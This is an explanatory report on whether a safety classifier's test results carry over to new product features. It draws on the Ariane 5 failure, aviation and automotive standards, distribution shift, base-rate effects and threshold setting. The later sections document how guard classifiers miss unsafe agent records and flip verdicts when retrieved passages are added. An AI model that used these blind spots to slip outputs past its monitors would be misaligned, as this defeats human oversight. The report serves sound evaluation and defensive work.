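The software belonged to the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's orientation and movement. One function aligned the instruments before launch and was useless after lift-off. On Ariane 4, engineers had let it run for 50 seconds after the system entered flight mode, so that they could stop the countdown in its last seconds and restart without waiting at least 45 minutes for a new alignment. They used this once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the function, but the project kept it for consistency with Ariane 4. It therefore ran for about the first 40 seconds of Ariane 5's flight.

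During that time it calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted that value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off the value became too large to convert, and the software had no protection against the resulting error.

Engineers had considered this kind of error and found seven variables that could cause it. They protected four and left the other three as they were to keep the computer's workload under 80%, reasoning that those three either had a physical limit or a large safety margin. That reasoning held for the horizontal value on Ariane 4. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had checked it against flight data. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the system's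 specification.

The rocket carried two of these units, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. The standby unit failed first, and the active one failed for the same reason about a twentieth of a second later. Each shut down its processor, as the specification required after any such error. The designers had been thinking of random hardware faults, which rarely affect two units at once. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket turned so sharply that the air tore it apart.

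Before the flight, the supplier had tested the unit rigorously for environmental conditions, but nobody had tested it with Ariane 5's trajectory. Simulations of the whole rocket used simpler software in place of the real units, which the project had planned to include until it reversed that decision in 1992. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board considered the reasons for the reversal technically valid, but saw "a definite risk in assuming" that the equipment had been validated by its own tests or "by previous use on Ariane 4". After the accident, engineers ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory, and it failed in the same way.

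Ariane 4's successful flights were good evidence that the software worked on Ariane 4's trajectories, but weak evidence of how it would handle a speed outside that range. A classifier's record in a chat assistant is similarly weak evidence of how it will perform in a different feature. That record may also be incomplete. A rocket failure is hard to miss, but a year without complaints about a classifier may mean only that nobody reported the harmful replies it passed.

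The Board also objected that the unit's specification listed no operating limits. It wanted to require them for every mission-critical device, because a stated speed limit would have exposed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory. The engineers had documented their reasoning about the three variables, but in so much material that outside reviewers could hardly have found it. The Board therefore recommended making all restrictions explicit to reviewers and including trajectory data in specifications and tests. In *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency promised to improve how equipment makers report their units' behavior, including failures, and how system designers report their intended use of those units. A classifier team likewise needs descriptions of the features before it can write useful limits for them.

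### A data sheet for a safety classifier

The FAA requires a data sheet that summarises a component's functions, limitations, assumptions, configuration and open problems. Below is an invented data sheet of this kind for a classifier that a company has tested on its chat assistant. It uses the test results from the worked example at the start.

| Item | Entry | What a new feature's team checks |
|---|---|---|
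| Configuration | Weights version 2.1, threshold 0.5 | Are both the same? |
| Function | Labels a reply safe or unsafe and gives a score | Does the feature need anything else, such as the type of harm? |
| Input form | The user's prompt and one complete reply, in plain text, up to 1,000 words | Are there longer outputs, fragments, retrieved passages or commands? |
| Generator | The company's chat model, version 5 | Does another model or version write the outputs? |
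| Language | English | What share of the outputs is in other languages? |
| Policy | General list of hazards, version 3 | Would both policies give the same outputs the same label? |
| Base rate | 10% of the test replies were harmful | How common is harm in a labelled sample from the feature? |
| Results | Recall 80%, false-positive rate 5%, precision 64%, on 1,000 replies | Are these good enough for the feature? |
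| Known problems | Misses some abuse written in abbreviations | Do the feature's users write this way? |

The base rate mainly affects the precision figure. The other assumptions also affect recall and the false-positive rate.

A second table can assign credit in the way the FAA does. These are the entries for a new feature that meets all the assumptions:

| Claim | Credit | Work left for the feature's team |
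|---|---|---|
| The verdict arrives in the documented format | Full | None |
| The verdict arrives within 100 milliseconds | Partial | Measure the delay on the feature's own servers |
| Recall is at least 80% | Partial | Label a sample of the feature's outputs and measure |
| The software withholds every flagged output | None | Test the feature's blocking code |

None of the three features the company wants to add meets all the assumptions. The document search tool sends retrieved passages along with the prompt, the story writer has its own policy, and the email agent produces commands. Under the FAA's rule, all three would lose the credit for recall. The company could avoid this by loosening the assumptions to something like "any English text", but that would repeat the mistake with Ariane, where engineers relied on a margin they had never checked against the new conditions. To justify broader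 assumptions, the company would have to test the classifier on a wider range of outputs, which may be worthwhile for ten more features but hardly for one.

### Where the comparison breaks down

An engineer could have found the Ariane fault by calculating the horizontal value from the planned trajectory and comparing it with the limit of a 16-bit integer. That limit is exact, and so is the rule for converting a number to a 16-bit integer. A classifier has no such limit. Its recall is a statistic over a population of outputs and can change with that population.

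Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful insults and 50% of harmful instructions. If a feature produces only these two kinds of harm, its recall is the average of the two figures, weighted by how common each kind is:

recall = (share of insults × 0.90) + (share of instructions × 0.50)

In the chat assistant, insults make up three quarters of the harmful replies, so recall is 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 80%. The company then launches a second English chat assistant, this one for hobby chemists, with the same generator, policy, threshold and base rate. Here three quarters of the harmful replies are dangerous instructions, so recall falls to 60% even though every assumption on the data sheet still holds.

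No list of assumptions would be complete, even if the company added the mix of harms, because the classifier may also catch some kinds of instructions more often than others, such as recipes for explosives more often than recipes for poisons. This matters because the FAA's procedure centrally requires the developer to justify that the original acceptance stays valid whenever the assumptions hold. A developer can do this for the format of a verdict, but for recall, meeting the assumptions only makes a similar result more likely. The table therefore gives only partial credit, and the feature's team still has to take a sample and test statistically whether the old figure holds.

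Safety engineers have long worked with failure rates for hardware, where a spare helps because two units rarely fail at the same moment by chance. But the two Ariane units failed together because they ran the same software on the same input. For the same reason, a second check by the same classifier adds little protection.

"Harmful" is also difficult to specify. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) noted that the car standard did not address the peculiarities of machine learning, and recommended different safety requirements depending on whether a function can be fully specified. Nobody can write a complete specification of a harmful story. A policy with examples comes closest, and people who apply it still disagree. So a miss isn't necessarily a defect that someone could repair before release. The classifier in the data sheet misses 20 of 100 harmful replies when it is working as expected.

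### What still applies

The rules about identity and change apply to a classifier almost as written. Fixed weights with a version number are as easy to identify as any other software, and new weights should void the earlier acceptance. The FAA also requires projects developed alongside a shared component to use the same configuration to get credit for reuse. A company that lets each feature adjust its own threshold or add its own layer therefore has several configurations to account for, even if the weights are identical.

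A list of the teams using the classifier and a shared record of problems are useful for the same reason as in aviation. If the story writer's team finds that the classifier misses abbreviations, the other teams need to know. Declared limits still help, since they can rule out a classifier before anyone labels any outputs. For example, a feature that produces Spanish text fails the language assumption. The classifier may still work well in Spanish, but the old evidence is not enough to establish that.

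The rule that exempts an unchanged component from a new review when it is used within its limits does not fully carry over to a classifier. The exemption can cover the classifier's format and perhaps its speed, but not its accuracy. This departs less from aviation practice than it may seem, because the FAA already leaves robustness and integration tests to the integrator, even for ordinary software whose behaviour engineers can trace line by line.

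Both industries match the amount of safety work to the severity of a failure. ISO 26262 grades safety requirements for cars from A to D, and aviation software has its own levels. Copying all the paperwork, which is designed to prevent crashes, might cost too much for a chat assistant, but a company could still scale its checks in the same way. It could ask for a few hundred labelled outputs from a tool that suggests document titles and several thousand from an agent that can delete files.

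### Standards written for machine learning

Newer standards allow for errors by a learned component and call for evidence from the setting where it will be used. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) extends the older car standards to risks from "output insufficiencies", meaning outputs that aren't good enough even though nothing has broken. It covers both AI that performs a function and AI that serves as a safety mechanism. In a car, an output-safety classifier would be the second kind.

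In the final draft, ISO explained that AI has too many applications, and changes too quickly, for one set of detailed requirements. Each project has to make its own argument that its AI is safe. A supplier's test results can support that argument but cannot replace it. The draft has sections on defining the range of inputs, on distribution shift (a difference between test data and the data in use), and on revalidating a model after retraining. It also provides for periodic review of the safety argument while the system is in use.

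Aviation has moved in the same direction, with tighter limits. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) presents a draft standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic control, on the principle that safety is "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". The developer has to state how many errors are acceptable and show that the model stays within that number. The draft covers only supervised models that stop learning before deployment, and it excludes functions whose failure would be more serious than level C, the middle of aviation's five levels. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments and hoped to publish in June 2026. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gives a target of 31 December 2026.

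In a 2026 paper, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, calls for evidence that an AI system works safely "within its declared operational domain", the range of conditions stated for it. It also calls for controls to ensure that the data represent that domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) also requires developers to define the operating conditions for the machine-learning part itself.

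The developer of a camera that recognises runways can describe much of its domain with measurements such as altitude, distance and visibility. There are no comparable measurements for "stories for small children", so the story writer's team can make its declaration more exact by attaching a few hundred of the story writer's outputs to the data sheet. Another team can then compare those with its own feature's outputs.

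## Why the same score means different things in different features

Comparing two features' outputs may show a team that they differ, but not which of the classifier's old test results still hold. That depends on whether harm is more common in one feature, the features produce different kinds of text, or their policies define harm differently.

To keep these apart, statisticians treat a feature as a joint distribution P(x, y), which gives the probability of each combination of an output x and its label y (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless). It factors in two ways:

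P(x, y) = P(y) × P(x | y)

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

P(y) is the base rate of harmful outputs, and P(x | y) describes what harmful and harmless outputs each look like. P(x) is the overall mix of outputs. P(y | x) is the labelling rule, the probability that a given output counts as harmful.

### Label shift, covariate shift and concept shift

*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines three kinds of distribution shift, each of which leaves one factor unchanged:

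- Label shift, or prior probability shift, changes the base rate P(y) but not P(x | y). After a company puts its chat assistant behind a paywall, for example, fewer malicious users may turn up, while the harmful replies that remain look the same as before.
- Covariate shift changes the mix P(x) but not the labelling rule P(y | x). The chat assistant for hobby chemists differs from the general one in this way, because it produces more instructions and fewer insults under the same policy.
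- Concept shift changes the labelling rule P(y | x) but not the mix P(x). A company that rewrites its policy without touching the feature causes a shift of this kind.

| Test result | Label shift | Covariate shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Carries over | May change | May change |
| False-positive rate | Carries over | May change | May change |
| Precision | Changes, but a team can recalculate it | May change | May change |
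| Calibration | Fails, but a team can correct the scores | Holds only if the score is right for every kind of output | Usually fails |

A classifier's recall depends only on what the harmful outputs look like, and its false-positive rate depends only on what the harmless ones look like. Label shift changes the proportion of harmful outputs but not what either kind looks like, so both rates stay the same.

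Under covariate shift both rates can change, which is why recall was lower in the hobby chemists' assistant. Calibration can fail too. Suppose that among outputs a classifier scores at 0.9, 96% of descriptions of violence are harmful, but only 60% of advice on drug doses is. If five sixths of these outputs describe violence and the rest give advice on doses, 90% are harmful and the classifier looks perfectly calibrated at that score. In a health feature with the opposite proportions, only 66% are harmful. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) gives a synthetic example in which adjusting scores on the old data gives a different result from adjusting them on the new data.

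Concept shift, a change in what counts as harmful, can make a classifier less accurate even when the outputs stay the same. In the worked example at the start, the classifier flagged 80 of the 100 harmful chat replies and 45 of the 900 harmless ones. Suppose a new policy permits 40 of the harmful replies it flagged and forbids 30 of the harmless replies it passed. The classifier's scores don't change, but its recall falls from 80% to 44% (40 of 90) and its precision from 64% to 32% (40 of 125). *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls this the hardest kind of shift because the change happens outside anything the classifier learned.

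A new feature often brings several shifts at once. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) studies the case where label shift and covariate shift occur one after the other. A story-writing feature with its own policy adds concept shift. Label shift is still worth working through separately because it is the only one of the three whose effects a team can calculate from the base rate alone.

### Rare harm lowers precision

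Suppose a classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. A company uses it in a role-play app, where 5% of the outputs are harmful, and in a document search tool, where 0.1% are. These are the results for 100,000 outputs from each:

| | Role-play app | Document search tool |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs | 5,000 | 100 |
| Harmful outputs flagged | 4,500 | 90 |
| Harmless outputs flagged | 950 | 999 |
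| Precision | 83% | 8% |
| F1 | 0.86 | 0.15 |

The classifier makes about the same number of false flags in both features, but very few of the document search tool's outputs are harmful, so a reviewer of that tool's outputs would open about twelve flagged ones for each harmful one.

A short formula connects these figures. Odds are a probability divided by its complement, so 83% corresponds to odds of about 4.7 to 1.

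odds that a flag is right = (recall / false-positive rate) × odds that an output is harmful

This classifier's likelihood ratio, which is its recall divided by its false-positive rate, is 90. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a study of tools that predict violent crime, shows how quickly the required ratio rises as the predicted event becomes rarer. At a base rate of 1%, a tool needs a likelihood ratio of at least 99 for half of its flags to be right. At 0.1%, the minimum is 999, so a classifier with 90% recall could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless output in 1,100.

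### Comparing F1 across benchmarks

F1 also depends on the base rate, because it is calculated from precision. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, held recall at 80% and the false-positive rate at 10%, and F1 fell from 0.842 to 0.016 as they lowered the base rate from 50% to 0.1%. *Anomaly Detection* (2021) shows that an evaluator can get a higher F1 on a hard dataset than on an easy one just by changing the share of positive examples.

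A classifier that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate b, so its F1 is 2b / (1 + b). At a base rate of 0.1%, that F1 is 0.002, so the document search tool's 0.15 is a large improvement over flagging everything. On a test set where 43.7% of the items are harmful, flagging everything scores 0.61. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, tested their own Polish classifier on such a set of prompts, and it scored 0.562, worse than flagging every prompt.

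Górski and colleagues also used Gadzi Język, a set of 520 Polish prompts, of which 505 concern crime. Their classifier had an F1 of 0.929 pooled over five categories of harm, and a rival classifier, Sójka, had 0.903. A program that gave every prompt the crime label and no other would have scored 0.910.

The base rate can also decide which of two classifiers looks better, as *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) warns. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives figures from Meta for two models that judge other models' outputs. Of 1,000 outputs, 83 broke the rules. Judge A caught 63 of them and wrongly flagged 133 others, while judge B caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. B has the higher F1, 0.47 against 0.45. If half the outputs had broken the rules and each judge had kept the same recall and false-positive rate, A would have the higher F1, 0.80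 against 0.69.

Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, which does not depend on the base rate. A scores higher on this metric. It suits their aim of comparing how often different generators break the rules, but it is less useful for choosing a classifier to block outputs. On these 1,000 outputs, A has 16 fewer misses but 64 more false flags, so it is the better choice only where a miss does more than four times as much harm as a false block.

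For a company with several features, F1 is therefore reliable only for comparing classifiers on one test set whose base rate is close to the feature's. A more portable method is to calculate precision from the benchmark's recall and false-positive rate, using the feature's base rate. But this assumes that only the base rate differs between the benchmark and the feature, and published results for the smallest version of Qwen3Guard suggest that this assumption can be far off.

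On the Polish set that was 43.7% harmful, Górski and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.766 and a false-positive rate of 8.5%, which imply a recall of about 69% and a precision of about 86%. Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Bielik Guard*, ran the same model on 3,000 random prompts from real Polish users, and only 11% of its flags were correct. They labelled only prompts that at least one classifier had flagged, so they could not measure recall. If recall was still 69%, about 3% of the prompts were harmful, and the lower base rate alone would have cut precision from 86% to about 21%. The rest of the drop came from the false-positive rate, which was roughly twice as high on real prompts. This may be because the harmless prompts were of a different kind, or because the two teams counted the "controversial" label differently.

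Górski and colleagues saw even larger differences in their own classifier. With fixed thresholds, it flagged 5.5% of the harmless texts in a validation set that resembled its training data, 10% in one outside test set and 86% in another. The last set consisted of social media posts that moderators had left up although many were full of insults, so both the texts and the rule for labelling them differed from those in the validation set. The Sójka classifier flagged only 23% of the same posts.

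### Correcting a score for a new base rate

A calibrated score is a probability, and it depends on how common harm was in the data used for calibration. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, worked out how to convert such a probability to a new base rate. The derivation is simplest in odds. By Bayes' theorem, if b is the old base rate:

odds that x is harmful = [P(x | harmful) / P(x | harmless)] × [b / (1 − b)]

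Under label shift, the first factor is the same in both features. Dividing the equation for the new base rate b′ by the one for b cancels it:

new odds = old odds × [b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)]

Suppose an output scores 0.90 on a scale calibrated for the role-play app, so its odds of being harmful there are 9 to 1. The overall odds of harm are 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.0526, in the role-play app and 0.001 / 0.999, or about 0.0010, in the document search tool. The correction multiplies the output's odds by the ratio of the second to the first, about 0.019, which gives odds of 0.171, or a probability of about 0.15. Nine out of ten outputs with this score are therefore harmful in the role-play app, compared with about one in seven in the document search tool. An output in that tool is more likely harmful than harmless only if its original score is above 0.98.

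The correction doesn't change how the classifier ranks outputs, so a team can get the same verdicts by correcting the scores or by moving the threshold. Even the first feature may need the correction because, as *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) explains, a classifier's scores normally reflect the class proportions of its training data. Wróbel and colleagues, for example, trained their classifier on texts of which about 45% were harmful.

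To use the formula, a team needs the new base rate. Under label shift, it can estimate this without any labels, since the share of outputs that the classifier flags depends on the base rate in a known way:

share flagged = recall × b′ + false-positive rate × (1 − b′)

In the document search tool, the classifier flags 1.089% of outputs, and solving for b′ gives the correct 0.1%. But when harm is rare, the estimate is sensitive to small errors in the false-positive rate. If the team assumed a rate of 1% but it was actually 1.2% there, the classifier would flag about 1.29% of outputs, and the team would conclude that 0.32% were harmful, more than three times the true figure.

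Whether label shift is a fair assumption depends on where the outputs come from. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, defend it for much of medicine, because a disease produces its symptoms in much the same way however many people have it. That reason doesn't apply to generative features. Harmful stories do not look like harmful chat replies, so correcting for the base rate alone would produce a precise but unreliable number for the story-writing feature. The assumption is more plausible when a company offers one chat assistant to two groups of customers with similar interests.

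### Setting the threshold from the costs of errors

Even two features with the same base rate may need different thresholds, because their mistakes do different amounts of damage. Let p be the calibrated probability that an output is harmful, c_FP the cost of blocking a harmless output and c_FN the cost of missing a harmful one. If correct verdicts cost nothing, blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, and showing the output has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Blocking is cheaper when:

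p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

The threshold is 0.5 if a miss is as bad as a false block, and 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2 if a miss is four times as bad. The table applies this to invented error severities and base rates. Its last column converts each threshold back to the scale the company calibrated for the role-play app, assuming that only the base rate differs.

| Feature | Base rate | Cost of a miss, in false blocks | Threshold on the corrected score | Threshold on the original score |
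|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play app | 5% | 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Document search tool | 0.1% | 4 | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| Children's story writer | 0.1% | 19 | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Email agent | 0.1% | 99 | 0.01 | 0.35 |

If the company used the role-play app's threshold of 0.20 for all four features, it would block too many outputs in the other three, even in the email agent, where a missed unsafe output does by far the most harm.

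The right threshold also depends on what happens after a flag. Elkan's general formula includes costs for correct verdicts. If a person reviews every flagged output and always decides correctly, each flag takes the same review time r whether or not the output is harmful, and the formula reduces to a threshold of r / c_FN. Elkan warns against getting such costs wrong, using a well-known dataset on bank loans as an example. The dataset's published costs include one for refusing a good customer but none for refusing a bad one, although refusing a loan has the same effect on the bank's cash either way.

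The formula works only with calibrated scores, as an example from Baygin and colleagues illustrates. They compared five thresholds on 2,000 synthetic cases with a base rate of 10%, weighting a miss 20 times as heavily as a false positive. The default threshold of 0.5 produced a loss of 414 units per 1,000 cases. The threshold that maximised F1, 0.568, produced the highest loss, 473.5. The lowest loss, 274, came from a threshold of 0.280, which they had chosen on separate data to reach 95% recall.

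With calibrated scores, the formula would have put the threshold at 1/21, or about 0.05. But these scores exaggerated the danger. Only about 5% of the cases that scored between 0.280 and 0.353 were positive, so a threshold of 0.05 on the raw scores would have produced many more false positives than the costs justified. Elkan recommends finding the threshold by experiment when a classifier's probabilities are distorted but its ranking is sound. Flores and colleagues point out that a fixed threshold doesn't require good calibration everywhere, as long as outputs scoring above the threshold are harmful at a higher rate than the threshold value and outputs scoring below it are harmful at a lower rate.

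### A bound on error in a new domain

Learning theorists have tried to limit how much worse a classifier can do in a new setting without assuming one particular kind of shift. The best-known result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. In its basic form, for a classifier h from a class of classifiers H:

ε_new(h) ≤ ε_old(h) + ½ d(old, new) + λ

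- ε_old(h) and ε_new(h) are the shares of outputs that h labels wrongly in each feature, counting misses and false positives together.
- d measures how far apart the two mixes of outputs are. For any two classifiers in H, take the share of outputs on which they disagree in each feature and find the difference. The largest such difference for any pair, doubled, is d.
- λ is the smallest total error that any one classifier in H can achieve, adding its error in the old feature to its error in the new one.

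The proof compares h with h*, the classifier that achieves λ. In the new feature, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½ d higher in the new feature than in the old one, where they disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound.

Concept shift shows why λ matters. In the earlier example, the new policy changed the labels of 70 of the 1,000 replies. The replies stayed the same, so d is zero. But every classifier must be wrong about each of those 70 under one policy or the other, so λ is at least 7%, and exactly 7% if H contains a classifier that applies either policy perfectly. In that case, the bound is the old error of 6.5% plus 7%, or 13.5%. The actual error under the new policy is also 13.5%, with 50 misses and 85 false flags.

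A team could not have calculated that bound without knowing which labels had changed. Estimating λ requires labels from the new feature, and Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that with enough of these, nobody would need to adapt the old classifier. When they classified product reviews as positive or negative, they treated λ as negligible because they reasoned that words of praise mean much the same for books as for kitchenware. A company cannot assume that λ is negligible when it classifies harm in two features with different policies. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) also stresses that bringing the two mixes closer together may not be enough if no classifier does well on both.

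The measurable part of the bound is also too loose to guarantee anything. A team has to estimate d from samples, so the theorem adds a term for sampling error. Ben-David and colleagues used simple classifiers with 1,600 inputs, each a word or pair of words, and had up to 6,000 unlabelled reviews per product type. With those numbers, the added term is about 9, but an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take nearly 100 million reviews of each type, and a language model would need even more because it is far more complex than these classifiers.

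Even with a tight bound on its overall error, a classifier could miss most harmful outputs. When 0.1% of outputs are harmful, a classifier that never flags anything has an error of only 0.1%. To guarantee 80% recall, the bound would have to be 0.02% or lower.

The distance between the mixes can still serve as a warning. Ben-David and colleagues approximated it by training a simple classifier to predict which product type a review came from. The more easily it could tell two types apart, the worse a sentiment classifier trained on one did on the other. A team can run the same test on unlabelled outputs from the chat assistant and the story writer. If the predictions are nearly always right, the team has good reason to distrust the old recall figure. Even if they are no better than chance, the features may have different policies, and the team would need labels made under the new policy to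 find out how many of the safety classifier's verdicts are now wrong.

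## When the text to be judged takes a new form

Researchers have measured how much accuracy a classifier loses when its input takes a new form. In an early case, developers applied toxicity filters to conversations with chatbots.

### From social media to chatbots

Most training data for toxicity classifiers used to come from social media, where people state abusive views openly. People who talk to a chatbot ask questions and give instructions, and a harmful request can be polite. For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 10,166 messages that users had sent to a public demonstration of the chatbot Vicuna, and ran four existing tools on a test set drawn from them.

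| Tool | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 84.3 | 11.7 | 20.6 |
| Google's Perspective | 90.9 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| HateBERT | 6.3 | 77.3 | 11.6 |
| ToxDectRoberta | 75.9 | 22.4 | 34.6 |

Three of the tools were usually right when they flagged a message but missed more than three quarters of the toxic ones, partly because of the threshold. Perspective caught only 2.7% of toxic messages at its recommended threshold of 0.7, whereas in a trial a threshold of about 0.04 missed only one toxic message in 48. But at the lower threshold Perspective flagged 39% of all messages, although only about 7% were toxic, so changing the threshold alone could not have made it usable.

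Lin and colleagues then trained the same small language model on different datasets. The model reached an F1 of 72.1 when trained on ToxicChat's own messages and 51.6 when trained on the best of six older datasets, which contains abuse that people direct at chatbots. Training on all six older datasets together gave an F1 of only 42.7, so adding more data did not make up for the difference in form.

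That gap has since mostly closed, as developers now train classifiers on conversations with AI. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) measured an F1 of 74.7 on ToxicChat for the smallest Qwen3Guard model, which has 0.6 billion parameters. The two studies' figures are only roughly comparable, because they may have scored different selections of messages and F1 depends on the share that are toxic. ToxicChat's labels describe what users wrote, not what the chatbot answered.

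### Agent records and written policies

The same small classifier did far worse on newer kinds of input. Pham and colleagues used three tests:

- ATBench contains records of long agent tasks, including the agent's tool calls (its commands to other programs) and the results. The classifier has to decide whether the agent behaved safely.
- PolicyGuardBench pairs agent records with a written policy and asks whether the agent broke it.
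- DynaBench also supplies a policy, which can change from one item to the next, along with an interaction to judge.

The table gives F1 on each test.

| Classifier | Made for | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | Prompts and responses | 7.3 | 59.5 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | Prompts and responses | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3Guard, 4B | Prompts and responses | 8.3 | 8.0 | 70.4 |
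| AgentDoG, 4B | Agent records | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| PolicyGuard, 4B | Policy violations by agents | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| DynaGuard | Changing policies | 60.5 | 59.3 | 75.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General use | 61.9 | 63.0 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | General use | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 |
| UniGuard, 0.6B | Several formats | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |

The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scored between 65.5 and 86.0 on four standard sets of chatbot responses, but its F1 on ATBench was only 9.8. If at least half of its flags there were right, it caught about 5% of the unsafe records. The four-billion-parameter version did no better.

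The classifier's confidence scores did not reveal this problem. Its expected calibration error was between 2 and 9 points on the response tests but 49 points on ATBench. A team that sent only low-confidence verdicts to human reviewers would have missed most of the errors.

Specialised classifiers also struggled outside their own format. PolicyGuard had the highest score on PolicyGuardBench and the lowest on ATBench, even though both tests consist of agent records. The two tests also use different definitions of a violation, so an unfamiliar layout can explain only part of the results. An agent can break a company rule without hurting anyone, or do harm that no written rule mentions. Some of the low scores on PolicyGuardBench therefore reflect this difference, and others reflect trouble reading logs.

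### Training on one case in several formats

To make a classifier less dependent on format, Pham and colleagues trained it on the same case in several forms. They took 1,000 cases from four public datasets and had a language model turn each into longer conversations, logs of a single agent and logs of several agents working together. For example, a plan to leak someone's data could appear as a direct request in one version and as a tool call deep inside a log in another. With about 8,500 examples of this kind, they trained the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard to do three things:

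1. Label each example correctly.
2. Represent versions of one case similarly inside the model if they share a label, and keep other examples apart.
3. Be only as confident about one version as its results on the other versions justify.

For the third goal, let c be the classifier's confidence in its verdict on one version. Let r be the average probability that it gives the correct label on the other versions of the case with the same label. Training adds a penalty:

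penalty = 0.2 × max(0, c − r − 0.05)² + 0.1 × max(0, r − c − 0.05)²

If c is 0.95 and r is 0.60, the penalty is 0.2 × 0.30² = 0.018. If the values are swapped, it is 0.009. The penalty for overconfidence is twice as large because an overconfident verdict takes effect without review, while an underconfident one only gives reviewers more work.

The resulting classifier, UniGuard, gained 45 points of F1 on average across the three tests, and its calibration error fell to between 6 and 10 points. Its F1 on eight standard tests of prompts and responses dropped by only 0.35 points on average. An eight-billion-parameter version was hardly better than the small one, which suggests that the original weakness came more from the training data than from the model's size.

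Much of the gain came from the labelled examples themselves. With only the first goal, ordinary training on those examples, F1 rose from 9.8 to 46.7 on ATBench and from 4.3 to 55.0 on PolicyGuardBench. The second goal raised F1 a good deal further on ATBench. The third barely changed F1 but made confidence thresholds carry over better to new tests. Pham and colleagues set a threshold above which the classifier would decide alone, aiming for it to decide at least 80% of the cases in a development set. On the three new tests, UniGuard decided 73% to 78% of the cases alone. Without the third goal it decided only 34% to 42%, which would have left most cases to reviewers.

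UniGuard's training data included agent logs, so ATBench tested it on a new log layout, not a wholly new kind of input. Pham and colleagues do not claim that it would cope with new areas of harm, new tools or new policies, and they warn that their synthetic logs may be simpler than real ones. The scores are also modest. On a test where half the items are unsafe, a program that flags everything has an F1 of 67, so a score of 66 or 65 can't by itself show that a classifier is ready to supervise an agent.

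### Retrieved documents

A smaller change of form happens when a document search tool gives the classifier its retrieved passages as well as the user's question. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, tested whether harmless passages alter a classifier's verdicts. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a generator answers with the help of retrieved documents.) They proceeded as follows:

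1. They gathered 6,795 harmful requests from seven benchmarks.
2. For each request, a search program picked the five best-matching passages from the English Wikipedia.
3. Eight generators answered the requests with the passages at hand, which produced 54,179 responses.
4. Five classifiers judged every response twice, once with the request alone and once with the request and the passages. Three were versions of Llama Guard, and two were OpenAI's gpt-oss models with instructions to act as classifiers.

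The response was identical both times, so the verdict should have been too, but it flipped in 8.4% of cases on average (5% to 15% across the classifiers). When the classifiers judged only the requests, adding passages flipped 10.9% of the verdicts (3% to 24%).

A flip can correct a mistake or introduce one. All the requests were harmful, so She and colleagues could directly count the regressions, flips that turned a right verdict wrong, and these made up 72% of the flips on requests. The responses had no labels, so the team labelled 150 flips by hand, 30 for each classifier, and found that 64% were regressions. The share ranged from a third for Llama Guard 3 to four fifths for Llama Guard 4. Combining the averages suggests that the passages made roughly 5.4% of the verdicts on responses wrong and corrected about 3.0%, a net loss of about 2.4 points of accuracy. This is far milder than the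 collapse on agent records, but a company that tested its classifier without passages would not know about it.

The length of the added text does not seem to be the main cause of the flips. A single passage was enough to produce most of them. When the classifiers judged responses, random passages produced nearly as many flips as relevant ones. A different search program reduced the flips for most classifiers but did not eliminate them.

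Only a third of the flips on harmless requests were regressions. Encyclopedia passages appear to push verdicts on requests towards "safe", which hides harm in harmful requests and prevents false alarms on harmless ones. A team could offset that shift with a lower threshold, but flips on responses went both ways. In a hand-labelled sample of 200, which also included responses to harmless requests, 46.5% of the flips went from safe to unsafe. Moving the threshold would fix some errors on responses and make others worse.

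The number of flips also depended on which generator wrote the response. Responses from Google's Gemma 7B caused the fewest flips in Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4 but the most in the smaller gpt-oss model. A flip rate measured with one generator may therefore be wrong for another.

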